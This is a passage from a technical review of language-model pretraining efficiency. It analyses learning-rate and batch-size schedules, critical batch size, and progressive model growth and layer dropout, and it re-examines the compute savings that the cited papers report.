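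Qiu and colleagues predicted the effect of a schedule by comparing two runs at equal intrinsic time and adding a correction proportional to the product of the learning-rate difference and the measured gradient noise. A single fitted constant of proportionality, 0.21, worked well across schedules, model sizes and run lengths. They also found that gradient noise was nearly proportional to the reducible loss, with a ratio that depended on how far the run had progressed but hardly at all on model size. If both findings hold exactly, switching schedules multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor at every model size, which shifts the frontier without changing its slope.

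This disagrees with the functional scaling law because of differences in the gradient noise. In the regression problem, random errors in the labels keep the gradients noisy however well the model has learned. Longer runs therefore need a lower constant rate, which slows learning and flattens the slope. If the noise shrinks along with the reducible loss, a constant rate doesn't have this drawback. Qiu and colleagues found their result puzzling, because text and images also contain unpredictability that no model can remove, and this should keep the gradients noisy. Their models spanned only a factor of eight in size, so they could have missed a small difference in slope.

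Particle physics provides tasks with almost no label noise. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) train networks to reproduce scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. A computer program calculates the correct answers, so the irreducible loss E is close to zero. This makes the slope much easier to measure than in language models, where it depends on a fitted E. The functional scaling law predicts that, without label noise, plain gradient descent has the same slope with a constant learning rate as with the best schedule, at least on tasks that aren't extremely easy. If a constant rate also scales worse on amplitudes, label noise can't be the reason. Adam might be the reason, because it rescales the gradients, so its steps don't necessarily shrink as the errors do.

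### From kernel regression to language models

The regression problem uses fixed features, squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas a language model learns its features and is trained with log loss and Adam. Despite these differences, the functional scaling law fits language models well when its constants are treated as free parameters. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* reports tests on models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. The law, fitted to a run with DeepSeek's step schedule, closely predicted the loss curves for cosine and WSD. For another 1-billion-parameter model, the schedule that minimized the predicted loss resembled WSD with a decay to far below 10% of the peak learning rate. Training with it gave a lower final loss than cosine, WSD or the step schedule.

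Dividing the learning rate by the size (norm) of the weights makes a large difference, since a step of a given length changes large weights relatively little. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made this adjustment in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained pairs of models with very different learning rates and weight sizes but the same ratio between them. Over 26 comparisons, the median gap between the loss curves was 0.0025, smaller than the shift of 0.011 to 0.016 from changing only the random seed in one of these setups.

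They then fitted the functional scaling law to four runs of a 124-million-parameter model and used it to predict the loss of two runs with Hyperball, a method that holds the size of each weight matrix fixed. The typical error was 0.021 with the adjusted rate and 0.251 with the ordinary one. A formula fitted to ordinary learning rates can therefore give large errors when the treatment of the weights changes. Without weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, the weights grow during training, so the effective rate falls even when the schedule is constant.

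It is still unclear whether language modelling is an easy or a hard task in the theory's sense. Bordelon and Mori looked at how the best peak learning rate changed with run length. For an image network, it stayed the same when the rate decayed, as the theory predicts for a hard task. For a GPT-style model with 125 million parameters, it fell as runs got longer, which suggests an easy task. Bergsma and colleagues found that linear decay outperformed WSD, which also suggests an easy task, but that the best peak rate for linear decay to zero hardly changed as runs got longer, which suggests a hard one.

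Luo and colleagues searched for the best schedules and got a long constant phase, but they fixed the peak at 3 × 10⁻⁴. In the derivation above, a constant phase appears whenever the ideal rate exceeds the highest one allowed, whatever the reason for the limit. Their constant phase may have appeared only because 3 × 10⁻⁴ was below the best peak for that model.

The shape of their cooldown also gives a rough estimate of q, because its exponent of 1.5 equals 2q − 1 if q = 1.25. The estimate is rough because it applies a formula for plain gradient descent to models trained with a different optimizer. If it is about right, a hard task would need s below 0.2, and cosine decay would be far from saturation. Linear decay to zero, cosine decay to zero and WSD with a cooldown to zero would all have the same slope in language-model training. The gap that Bergsma and colleagues measured between linear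 decay and WSD would then come entirely from the constant factors that the theory leaves out.

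## Batch-size schedules

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so enlarging the batch late in a run reduces jitter much as lowering the learning rate does. Larger batches also require fewer updates for the same number of tokens, so a laboratory with enough chips can finish sooner. In two sets of experiments, growing the batch cut the number of updates by 36 to 43% at the same compute and nearly the same loss. Researchers disagree about when the batch should grow. Most of the experiments that favour growing it late kept the learning rate constant, so the larger batch reduced jitter that a cooldown would otherwise have reduced.

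### The trade between steps and data

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a larger batch speeds up training, starting from a single update. Let G be the gradient over all the data, and V the total variance of the gradient from one example to the next. The average over a batch of B examples then has variance V/B. If the loss is equally steep in every direction, with steepness h, a step of size ε changes it on average by

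−ε|G|² + ½hε²(|G|² + V/B).

The first term is progress and the second is overshoot, which noise makes worse. With the best step size, the loss falls by

(|G|²/2h) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = V/|G|².

Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per update when the batch is much smaller than the gradient noise scale, B_noise. If the batch is already much larger than B_noise, each update uses twice the data and makes almost no extra progress.

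Let S_min be the number of updates a run would need without any noise. With batches of size B it needs S = S_min(1 + B_noise/B) updates. The number of examples it processes is E = BS (here E is not the irreducible loss), which works out as E_min(1 + B/B_noise). E_min is the smallest number of examples that could reach the same loss, and it equals B_noise × S_min. It follows that

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

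Compute is proportional to the number of examples, so the formula gives the price of time in compute.

| Batch size ÷ noise scale | Steps ÷ minimum | Data ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

If a run takes twice the minimum steps, the first bracket is 1, so the second must also be 1, and the run needs twice the minimum data. At 1.5 times the minimum steps, the first bracket is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the run needs three times the minimum data. Compared with the first run, the second takes 25% fewer steps but uses 50% more compute.

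McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min. At this batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples, so it uses twice the minimum compute. Later papers often use the term for the largest batch that does no noticeable harm, which is a stricter standard. Kaplan and colleagues derive their batch-size correction from the same formula.

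The formula fitted most of the training runs well, on tasks including image recognition, language modelling and computer games. The critical batch size ranged from 20 examples to more than 10 million, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten.

### Why the useful batch size grows

As the loss falls, the gradient G shrinks, but the variation between examples' gradients, V, stays about the same, so the noise scale V/|G|² rises. If the gradient halves in length and V doesn't change, the noise scale quadruples. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale typically rose by a factor of ten or more during training. Larger models had higher noise scales, but only because they reached lower losses.

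A lower learning rate raises the noise scale, because the weights settle closer to the minimum, where the gradient is smaller. In one experiment, cutting the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 raised the noise scale by about the same factor.

This suggests enlarging the batch during the run, but their theory predicts only a small benefit. At any moment, using a slightly larger batch requires B²/B_noise extra examples for each step it saves. The best schedule keeps this number constant throughout the run, since otherwise moving examples from one part of the run to another would save steps. The batch size should therefore grow as the square root of the noise scale. For an image classifier whose noise scale grew as the square root of the number of steps, the best schedule changes the 1 on the right of the steps-data relation to 0.96. A run that would have taken twice the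 minimum steps and data then takes 1.98 times the minimum of each, a saving of 1%. In practice, increasing the batch size helped somewhat more, perhaps because the learning rate grew with it and so had a longer warmup.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the noise scale is a useful guide for language models. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent and equal steepness in every direction, and neither holds for a language model trained with Adam. They measured the critical batch size directly by starting several branches from a checkpoint with different batch sizes, scaling the learning rate by the square root of the batch size, and training each branch on 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with any smaller batch.

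For OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude and, for the larger model, did not follow the same trend. The noise scale explains why the useful batch size grows, but it seems a poor way to choose a batch size. The direct measurement is also rough, because a tolerance of 0.01 at a loss of 2.55 is equivalent to about 8% of the compute by the Chinchilla constants.

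### OLMo with 43% fewer steps

Merrill and colleagues then trained the 1-billion-parameter model using a batch-size schedule based on these measurements. The batch size started at 1,024 sequences and doubled after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. At each doubling, they multiplied the learning rate by √2, on top of its cosine decay. After 608 billion tokens, they reduced the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion tokens. Two other runs used the same number of tokens with a fixed batch size. The table shows the results after the cooldown.

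| Batch size, in sequences | Steps saved | Training loss | Loss on correct answers, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

The growing batch gave the lowest training loss, by about twice the typical variation between identical runs. The large fixed batch's loss was 0.002 higher than the small one's, which is within that variation, and it took 75% fewer steps. On training loss alone, a laboratory that wants to finish training sooner could use the large batch from the beginning.

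The disadvantage of the growing and large batches is clearer in the last column, which shows how well each model predicted the correct answers to sets of exam and common-sense questions. The growing batch did 0.8% worse than the small one, and the large batch did 1.9% worse. Saving steps this way may therefore slightly reduce performance, though small differences on such tests are hard to measure reliably.

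### Replacing learning-rate cuts with larger batches

A larger batch and a lower learning rate both reduce noise, so a trainer can use one in place of the other. In plain gradient descent, two updates at learning rate η/2 and batch size B process 2B examples, as does one update at rate η and batch size 2B. For small η, both options move the weights the same distance on average. They also add the same noise. If σ² is the variance of the gradient on one example, the two small steps add variance 2 × (η/2)²σ²/B, which equals the η²σ²/(2B) added by the large step. Doubling the batch therefore works as well as halving the rate and takes half as many updates.

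Adam needs a different ratio of learning-rate decay to batch growth because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. When gradients are mostly noise, that size shrinks as 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so a larger batch makes the steps longer. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the learning rate η by √2 and doubling the batch whenever the original schedule would halve η. The effective step size, proportional to η√B, then stays the same.

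The saving depends on the original schedule. Suppose it has lowered the rate to a fraction f of its peak. Seesaw has by then multiplied the batch by 1/f, so it makes only f updates for each update of the original run. The total number of updates falls from T to the sum of f over the run, and the fraction saved is 1 minus the average of f. Their derivation uses a quarter of a cosine wave, f = cos(πt/2T), which gives

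(1/T)∫₀ᵀ cos(πt/2T) dt = 2/π ≈ 0.637,

so the most that Seesaw can save is 36.3% of the updates. The usual half-wave cosine to zero has an average of 0.5, as does linear decay, so by the same formula the limit would be 50% without warmup. WSD with a linear cooldown over the last 20% of the run has an average of 0.9, which leaves only 10% to save. These are limits because the batch would have to grow without bound as the learning rate approached zero.

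Meterez and colleagues tested Seesaw on models with 150, 300 and 600 million parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Near the estimated critical batch size, cosine and Seesaw reached losses of 3.0353 and 3.0346 at 150 million parameters, 2.8696 and 2.8700 at 300 million, and 2.7128 and 2.7132 at 600 million. Seesaw took about 36% fewer updates for the same compute. It shortens the time needed to reach the compute-performance frontier, provided that the laboratory has extra chips for the larger batches, but it does not move the frontier.

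Enlarging the batch stopped working as a substitute for lowering the learning rate when the batch was too large from the start. At about four times the critical batch size, the 150-million-parameter model finished 0.010 worse with Seesaw than with cosine, and still larger batches widened the gap. The substitution fails because so little gradient noise is left at these sizes. For example, if an Adam-like optimizer takes steps of fixed length on a parabola with no noise, the weights hop back and forth across the minimum at a distance set by the learning rate, and no batch size can bring them closer.

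The theory also implies a limit on how fast the batch can grow. If the batch grows and the learning rate doesn't fall enough, the effective step size increases until training becomes unstable. In one test, quadrupling the batch at each stage without changing the rate did worse than halving the rate. Meterez and colleagues argue that raising the rate with the batch, as in the OLMo experiment, would eventually make training diverge. The OLMo run may have avoided this because it doubled the batch only twice and its cosine schedule was lowering the rate at the same time.

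### When to enlarge the batch

The OLMo schedule enlarged the batch as soon as the critical batch size allowed. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends enlarging it later. It applies the functional scaling law to runs with a constant learning rate and a fixed number of tokens. The best batch size grows throughout the run on easy tasks, but on hard tasks it stays as small as the hardware allows until near the end, then grows. This late growth phase takes up a smaller share of longer runs, and the share shrinks by the same power law as that of the decay phase in the theory of learning rates.

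The argument for switching from small batches to large ones during training is that the run reaches the same loss as one that uses large batches throughout, in the same number of updates, but uses far fewer tokens in its early updates. At the same learning rate, small-batch and large-batch runs learn about the same amount in the same number of updates, and differ mainly in jitter. When the small-batch run switches to large batches, its extra jitter fades and its loss quickly drops to that of the large-batch run.

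Wang and colleagues saw this catch-up in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One model had 1 billion parameters, with 209 million active per token, and trained on about 0.4 trillion tokens. Another had 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. For the same number of tokens, switching the batch size late gave a lower loss than switching it early or keeping it fixed. In a finer sweep, switching after about 70% of the tokens worked best.

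Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-wrote that study, reached the same conclusion with smaller models in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters at a constant learning rate, starting with batches of 0.49 million tokens and quadrupling the batch size whenever the loss stopped falling quickly. A run that grew to 7.8 million tokens per batch used about a quarter as many tokens as a run with that batch size throughout, and nearly matched its final loss.

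That fourfold saving is relative to a wasteful baseline. A batch of 7.8 million tokens is about 30 times the critical batch size that Meterez and colleagues assumed for a 150-million-parameter model. Their runs were much shorter, though, and longer runs can use larger batches. A lab that already used a sensible fixed batch size would save less.

The constant learning rate matters even more. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that multiplying the batch by 16 gave almost the same loss curve as dividing the rate by 16, as did multiplying the batch by 4 and dividing the rate by 4. A late increase in batch size therefore substitutes for a cooldown in a run without one, and some of its advantage over a fixed batch comes from the equivalent of learning-rate decay. The Seesaw experiments support this reading, because the learning rate fell in both runs and the growing batch saved updates without lowering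 the loss.

However, the two papers disagree about how large a learning-rate cut a given increase in batch size can replace. Under Seesaw's formula for Adam, a 16-fold increase should replace only a fourfold cut. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried that fourfold cut, and the loss curve was noticeably different. Their batches may have been large enough that noise no longer determined the size of Adam's steps, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

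Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, argue that the steps-data relation fails during the constant phase of WSD. Under that relation, a smaller batch always needs less data to reach a given loss, but in their runs, larger batches needed less data to reach losses below a certain level. By the formula for a single update, a small step lowers the loss only if B is greater than about ½hεB_noise. As the noise scale B_noise rises, a small batch at a fixed learning rate eventually stops making progress. The smallest workable batch therefore grows during training, and so does the batch that needs the least data.

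Every batch size here had the same learning rate, 6 × 10⁻⁴, but the original relation assumes the best rate for each batch size. A lower rate would have let the small batches continue to improve. The result is therefore a useful warning for anyone who fixes the learning rate, but it does not refute the original relation.

In tests on two Qwen3-type models, a gradual schedule raised the batch from 2 to 4, 5 and 6 million tokens at intervals of 125 billion tokens. Both models had lower training losses and higher exam scores than with a fixed batch of 4 million. The gradual schedule doesn't save time, because it takes about 140,000 updates to train on 500 billion tokens, compared with 125,000 for the fixed batch. Raising the learning rate along with the batch brought no further gain. The gradual schedule was still better when the learning rate followed a cosine schedule or a cooldown to 10%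 of its peak, so it was not only a substitute for learning-rate decay, although neither of these reduced the rate to zero. With weight decay of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the advantage almost disappeared.

Part of the dispute is about whether to save time or to save compute and data. Suppose a run quadruples its batch size once. If it switches after 30% of its tokens, it makes 47.5% as many updates as a run that keeps the small batch throughout. If it switches after 70%, it makes 77.5% as many, or 63% more than with the early switch. For a fixed number of tokens, switching late therefore reaches a lower loss but makes the run longer. A laboratory may prefer to switch early if it is short of time, and late if it is short of compute or data. For runs whose learning rate decays to zero, there is still little evidence in favor of switching late.

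### Batch schedules in large models

Developers of large models have mostly enlarged the batch early. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta began training its 405-billion-parameter model with batches of 4 million tokens. Meta doubled both the batch size and the sequence length after 252 million tokens, then doubled the batch again to 16 million tokens after 2.87 trillion. It used smaller batches at first for stability and larger ones later for efficiency, and saw few loss spikes. The final batch size is close to the plateau of 17 million tokens measured on the much smaller OLMo models.

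*LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the batch-size schedules of two Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3's batch grew from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens, and MiniMax-01's grew from 16 million tokens to 32, 64 and then 128 million. Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so their batches stopped growing after roughly 18% and 3% of the run, far earlier than the 70% in the late-switching experiments. But both models also had a decaying learning rate, and at this scale the time saved is very valuable.

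Another drawback of small batches is that each update involves too little work to keep all the chips in a large cluster busy. Counts of updates and tokens don't reflect this. In one configuration studied by Lyu and colleagues, a batch of 16 sequences used only 8 chips, while a batch of 256 used 64. They measured how long Llama 2 13B took to reach a fixed loss under four setups. When the batch size grew during training, it went from 32 to 128 to 512 sequences.

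| Setup | Tokens needed, billions | Tokens per second | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch | 51.3 | 112,000 | 127 |
| Growing batch | 34.0 | 83,100 | 114 |
| Growing batch, work redivided among chips at each change | 34.0 | 100,500 | 94 |
| Batch size and division of work chosen together | 28.3 | 96,500 | 81 |

Growing the batch saved 34% of the tokens, and therefore 34% of the compute, but only 11% of the time. A laboratory that rents the whole cluster by the hour would save 11% of its bill. Most of the remaining gain came from changing how the software divided the model and data among the chips whenever the batch size changed.

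### The best batch under a deadline

A deadline changes the best batch size most when training text is scarce. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens. Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each size. Each run kept its batch size fixed, so the results concern the choice of batch size, not how to vary it during training.

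With no time limit, the largest model did best with batches of 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens. It reached a loss of 2.977 after 20 passes through the text, or about 76,000 updates. With batches of 512 sequences, the best loss was 3.124, after 8 passes and about 3,800 updates. More passes led to overfitting and made the model worse on new text. The noise in small batches seems to delay overfitting here, and more training with large batches can't make up for the lack of it.

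The deadline therefore determines how much of this benefit a run can get. With time for 8,000 updates, a large batch on 64 chips gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model its lowest loss, because training with a small batch would have covered too little text. With time for 32,000 updates, a small batch on 16 chips did better than larger batches on more chips. Using every available chip to enlarge the batch in the longer run would have raised both the loss and the cost.

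Min measured time in updates, which assumes that an update takes the same time at any batch size if there are enough chips. Real clusters only approximate this. Extra chips can also shorten each update instead of enlarging the batch. In Min's simulation of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, eight times as many chips made training 2.7 times faster at the same batch size and loss, so each run would use about three times as many chip-hours.

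## Growing the model during training

Progressive training starts with a small model and enlarges it partway through the run. This can reduce total compute because a smaller model uses less compute per token. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (Bu, 2025) reports a roughly fivefold saving with almost no increase in final loss. Most of that saving seems to be real for the largest model tested. For the smallest, the saving is closer to twofold, and a fixed-size run with a better-chosen model size would probably use even less compute. Other experiments have shown smaller savings or none.

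### What a growing model costs

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, has an embedding layer that turns each token into a list of numbers, a stack of similar layers that process these lists, and an output layer. Bu starts training with zero or one layers in the stack and later adds the rest in a single step.

Let N_small and N_large be the numbers of parameters before and after growth, τ the update at which the model grows, and T the total number of updates. With B tokens per batch, the run costs

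6B(τN_small + (T − τ)N_large).

A model that has its full size throughout costs 6BTN_large. Dividing the first cost by the second gives the share of the compute that progressive training needs:

1 − f(1 − r), where f = τ/T and r = N_small/N_large.

In the main runs, the model grew after 80% of the updates. If the small model has 2% of the large one's parameters, the share of compute used is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.216, a saving of 4.6 times. The last 20% of the updates still train the large model, so the saving can't exceed 5 times, however small the starting model is. The table applies the formula to the main GPT-2 runs.

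| Final model | Starting model | r | Share of compute | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, 12 layers | 39 million, zero layers | 31% | 45% | 2.2× |
| 124 million, 12 layers | 46 million, one layer | 37% | 50% | 2.0× |
| 7 billion, 60 layers | 0.15 billion, zero layers | 2% | 22% | 4.6× |
| 7 billion, 60 layers | 0.27 billion, one layer | 4% | 23% | 4.3× |

Bu describes the speedup as fivefold at both sizes, but for the 124-million-parameter model that is true only if one leaves out the output layer, which accounts for most of the starting model's compute. Kaplan and colleagues made the same omission, and it distorted their scaling exponent.

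### New layers and mixing time

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so a new layer that outputs zero leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Setting all the new weights to zero achieves this, but where a layer applies two weight matrices in a row, it also prevents both from learning. The gradient for each matrix contains the other's output or weights as a factor, so both matrices stay at zero.

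Bu got good results from adding layers with random weights and from adding copies of an existing layer. Both make the loss jump when the model grows, but the new layers then learn quickly. Copying a layer and setting only its last matrix to zero avoids the jump and trains just as fast. A zero-layer model has no layers to copy, so its new layers have to be random. When the starting model already had several layers, random layers worked best when placed after the old ones, and copying the whole stack worked better than repeating its last layer.

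After a model is grown, its loss falls towards that of a model that was large from the start. The time until the two losses meet is called the mixing time. A 12-layer GPT-2 grown from one layer took about 16 billion tokens, or 30,000 updates, to catch up, whether it grew after 10% or 60% of the run. Quadrupling the batch size after growth gave a similar final loss in far fewer updates, so mixing seems to depend on the amount of text rather than the number of updates.

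The trainer can therefore use two short runs to decide when to grow the model. One run trains at full size, the other grows right after the warmup, and both stop when their losses meet. The long run should then grow at least one mixing time before the cooldown starts. In the main runs, the constant phase ended at update 540,000 and the estimated mixing time was 40,000 updates. Bu grew the model at update 480,000, which left a margin of 20,000 updates.

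### Why cosine decay requires earlier growth

New layers need a high learning rate to catch up. Under WSD, GPT-2 models could grow as late as about 80% of the way through the run, while under cosine decay they failed to catch up if they grew at about 50% or later. For ResNet, an image-recognition network, the limits were about 80% under WSD and about 70% under cosine decay.

Bu explains the difference with a bound from convex optimization. If the new layers are random, growing the model adds at most about

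(Σ_{t≤τ} ηₜ / Σ_{t≤T} ηₜ) × (L*_small − L*_large)

to the final loss, where L* is the lowest loss that each model could reach. The first factor is the fraction of the run's total learning rate that went to the small model. Ignoring the warmup, growth at 80% under WSD with a linear cooldown over the last 20% makes this fraction 89%. Cosine decay gets there after only 58% of the run, because it takes its large steps early. The bound therefore predicts roughly the right difference between the two schedules.

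It is much less accurate about the size of the penalty. A zero-layer model has to predict the next token from only the current token and its position, so its best loss is far above a deep model's. Adding 89% of that difference to the final loss would make the final model much worse, yet the measured penalty was tiny. Why a grown model catches up so completely is still unexplained.

### Results, and the length of the baseline

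With WSD and growth at 80% of the run, the final loss was within 0.5% of that of a model trained at full size throughout at 124 million parameters, and within 0.2% at 7 billion. Bu also mapped loss against compute in 150 runs, combining final models of 12, 24 and 36 layers with five starting depths and ten growth times. Starting with zero or one layers gave nearly the best loss at every amount of compute. Deeper starting models used more compute but did not allow growth to be delayed noticeably. Growing in several stages, such as from zero to two layers and then to twelve, did not help.

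These savings are measured against a full-size run, so their significance depends on how good that run was. The 124-million-parameter model made 600,000 updates, each on a batch of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. It therefore trained on 315 billion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model used batches of 64 passages. If it made the same number of updates, it trained on 39 billion tokens, or only 5.6 per parameter. The usual estimate of the best ratio is about 20, so the smaller model's baseline run was far too long and the larger model's was too short.

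At 2,500 tokens per parameter, a small gap in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the smaller full-size run would have had only 0.5% higher loss if it had been planned for 76% of its tokens. Progressive training used 45% of the full run's compute, a 2.2-fold saving. If its loss was also 0.5% higher, the saving at equal loss was about 1.7-fold.

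A 124-million-parameter model is also a poor use of so much compute. The same formula predicts that a fixed-size model with about 530 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, would match the full run's loss with a sixth of its compute, which is less than half of what the progressive run used. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from a different dataset and optimizer and from much shorter runs relative to model size. Even so, a result at this size mainly matters to a laboratory that wants a very small model, perhaps because it takes little compute to run.

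The 7-billion-parameter result is more impressive. By the same formula, its baseline used only about 17% more compute than the best fixed-size run with the same loss. After allowing for that and for the 0.2% gap, progressive training would still have a compute multiplier of about 3.7, although this estimate is based on very few runs. The grown model also caught up on less than 8 billion tokens, half of what the 12-layer model needed. This is a little surprising, and mixing time may depend on batch size or model size after all.

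### The shorter control run

The small model's training still helped after the growth, even though the jump in loss seemed to wipe out its progress. To check whether the last 120,000 updates alone could explain the grown model's performance, Bu trained a full-size model for 120,000 updates with its own complete WSD schedule. That model finished with a clearly higher loss than the grown model.

Bu describes this as a comparison at the same compute, which is nearly right at 7 billion parameters, where the progressive run uses only 9% more compute than the control. At 124 million parameters, the 480,000 zero-layer updates use as much compute as 151,000 full-size ones, so the progressive run uses 2.3 times the control's compute. A control with the same compute as the progressive run would make 271,000 updates. The Chinchilla formula predicts that its loss would be 1.6% above that of the full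 run, compared with 3.9% for the shorter control, so progressive training should still reach a lower loss, but by a much smaller margin.

The control also keeps the model size fixed, so it can't show whether a different size would have used the compute better. Another set of experiments comes closer to testing that. Bu trained Llama-type models with 0.25 to 2 billion parameters on 50 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-type models with 0.2 to 0.5 billion active parameters on 100. Progressive training needed 3 to 5 times less compute, and its advantage grew with scale. According to the Chinchilla formula, a fixed-size run at 1 billion parameters uses only 6% more compute than the best choice of size at 50 tokens per parameter, and 23% more at 100. The baselines were therefore much closer to the frontier than the 124-million-parameter one, which makes these experiments the best evidence that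 the method improves the trade-off.

The advantage can't keep growing indefinitely, although it looks like a steeper frontier. It grows partly because the embedding and output layers make up a smaller fraction of a larger model, which lowers r. Once r is close to zero, growth at 80% of the run cuts compute by at most a factor of 5, unless the grown model ends with a lower loss than the full-size one. Larger models would have to grow later in the run to save more. Chen and colleagues measured much smaller multipliers for their deepened models.

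### Experiments in which growth did not help

Singh, Band and Adeli (2026), in *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining*, compared models grown during training with models trained at full size, using equal compute. Their larger grown models went from 8 layers to 16 in four stages, reaching the size of Llama 3.2 1B. With text in the standard random order and a budget of 2.5 billion tokens, the grown model averaged 34.2% on five benchmarks and the full-size model 37.4%. On varied text, the grown model had a loss of 3.39, compared with 3.04 for the full-size model. At the size of GPT-2 small, the benchmark scores were about equal, and the grown model again had the higher loss.

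The two sets of results may be compatible, because these runs were so short. The larger models were trained on only about 2 tokens per parameter, and their total budget was less than a sixth of the mixing time Bu measured. The starting model also had half the final number of layers, which limits the possible saving. After each expansion, Singh and colleagues froze the old layers for a while and trained only the new ones.

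Making the text harder as the model grew raised the average score to 39.1%, although the loss was still worse than the full-size model's. With 20 billion tokens, this combination scored 42.3%, compared with 39.7% for a full-size model that saw the text in order of difficulty and 38.4% for one that saw it in random order. The random-order result is suspicious because the loss on the varied text was higher than after 2.5 billion tokens. The longer experiment also did not test growth alone, so it is unclear whether that would have caught up.

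Growth may also affect what a model learns at a given loss. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIDAS, which repeatedly copies the middle block of layers until the model reaches its full depth. With six stages and time in stage i proportional to i², the average depth is 81% of the final depth, which cuts training compute by a factor of 1.24. All the models in the paper trained on 500 billion tokens.

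The smallest model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, was worse at recalling facts with this schedule than with standard training. It scored 11.7% instead of 13.2% on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory, but 29.0% instead of 23.5% on mathematical word problems. At 2 and 8 billion parameters, the same schedule did not reduce recall, though a more aggressive schedule did at 2 billion. The advantage in mathematics persisted at both sizes.

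The saving is less certain. The smallest model's loss was 2.009 with MIDAS and 1.996 without. By the Chinchilla constants, closing that gap would take about 30% more compute, which would cancel the saving. However, the constants may not suit these models, which were also trained to fill in missing text. In the two larger models, the gap was only 0.003.

### Training random parts of a full-size model

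A trainer can also save compute by creating the whole model at the start and running only some of its layers at each update. Every parameter then gets some training early on, which may help with memorization. *Efficient Stagewise Pretraining via Progressive Subnetworks* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called RAPTR. Each update uses the first and last layers and a random selection of the layers between them, and the selection grows in stages until it includes every layer.

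One test of RAPTR used a 24-layer model with 1.6 billion parameters. After a short phase at full depth, the updates used an average of 12 layers, then 16, 20 and finally 24. The final loss was 2.06, the same as with standard training, which used 1.2 times as much compute. Growing the model by stacking copied layers, with the same compute as RAPTR, gave a loss of 2.08. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, RAPTR scored 25.8%, standard training 25.0% and stacking 20.1%. RAPTR was also 1.19 times faster than standard training, but only with software designed to skip layers efficiently across many chips.

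Layer dropout is a smoother version of the same idea. Each layer has its own probability of being skipped, and the software draws separately for every passage of text. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, tested how this probability should change with depth and time. In their best schedule, layer l out of L, counting from zero, has a skip probability of

p = p_max × l/(L − 1) × (1 − t/T)

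at update t. The average over depth is half of p_max, and averaging over time halves it again, so the schedule saves p_max/4 of the compute in the stack. The table shows how much different schedules changed the loss of a 906-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Compute saved in the stack | Constant, equal in all layers | Constant, higher in later layers | Rising over time, higher in later layers | Falling over time, higher in later layers |
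|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.54% | +0.42% | +1.34% | −0.06% |
| 10% | +1.26% | +1.01% | +3.15% | +0.10% |
| 20% | +2.82% | +2.34% | +7.04% | +1.55% |

It was clearly best to skip fewer layers as training went on and worst to skip more. Panigrahi and colleagues found the same with an older method that skips more layers over time. In a toy problem, that method failed to learn the most complex patterns, probably because too little of the network was active late in training, when the network would normally have learned them.

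Elhoushi and colleagues recommend stronger dropout for larger models, but the evidence is mixed. At 1.8 billion parameters, a schedule that saved 15% of the compute lowered the loss from 1.849 to 1.836, but the model scored lower than the full-depth one on nine of eleven benchmarks and tied on the other two. At 3.9 billion, a saving of 20% raised the loss from 1.732 to 1.745. Interpolating between the two full-depth models suggests that a slightly smaller one could have reached 1.745 with about 16% less compute, so dropout gained very little. The largest saving, 25%, was for an 8.2-billion-parameter model with no full-depth run for comparison.

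These percentages also leave out the output layer. The models' dimensions imply that it accounts for about 7% of the compute in the 3.9-billion-parameter model but 44% in the smallest, 271-million-parameter model. A 10% saving in the smallest model's stack therefore cuts its total compute by less than 6%.

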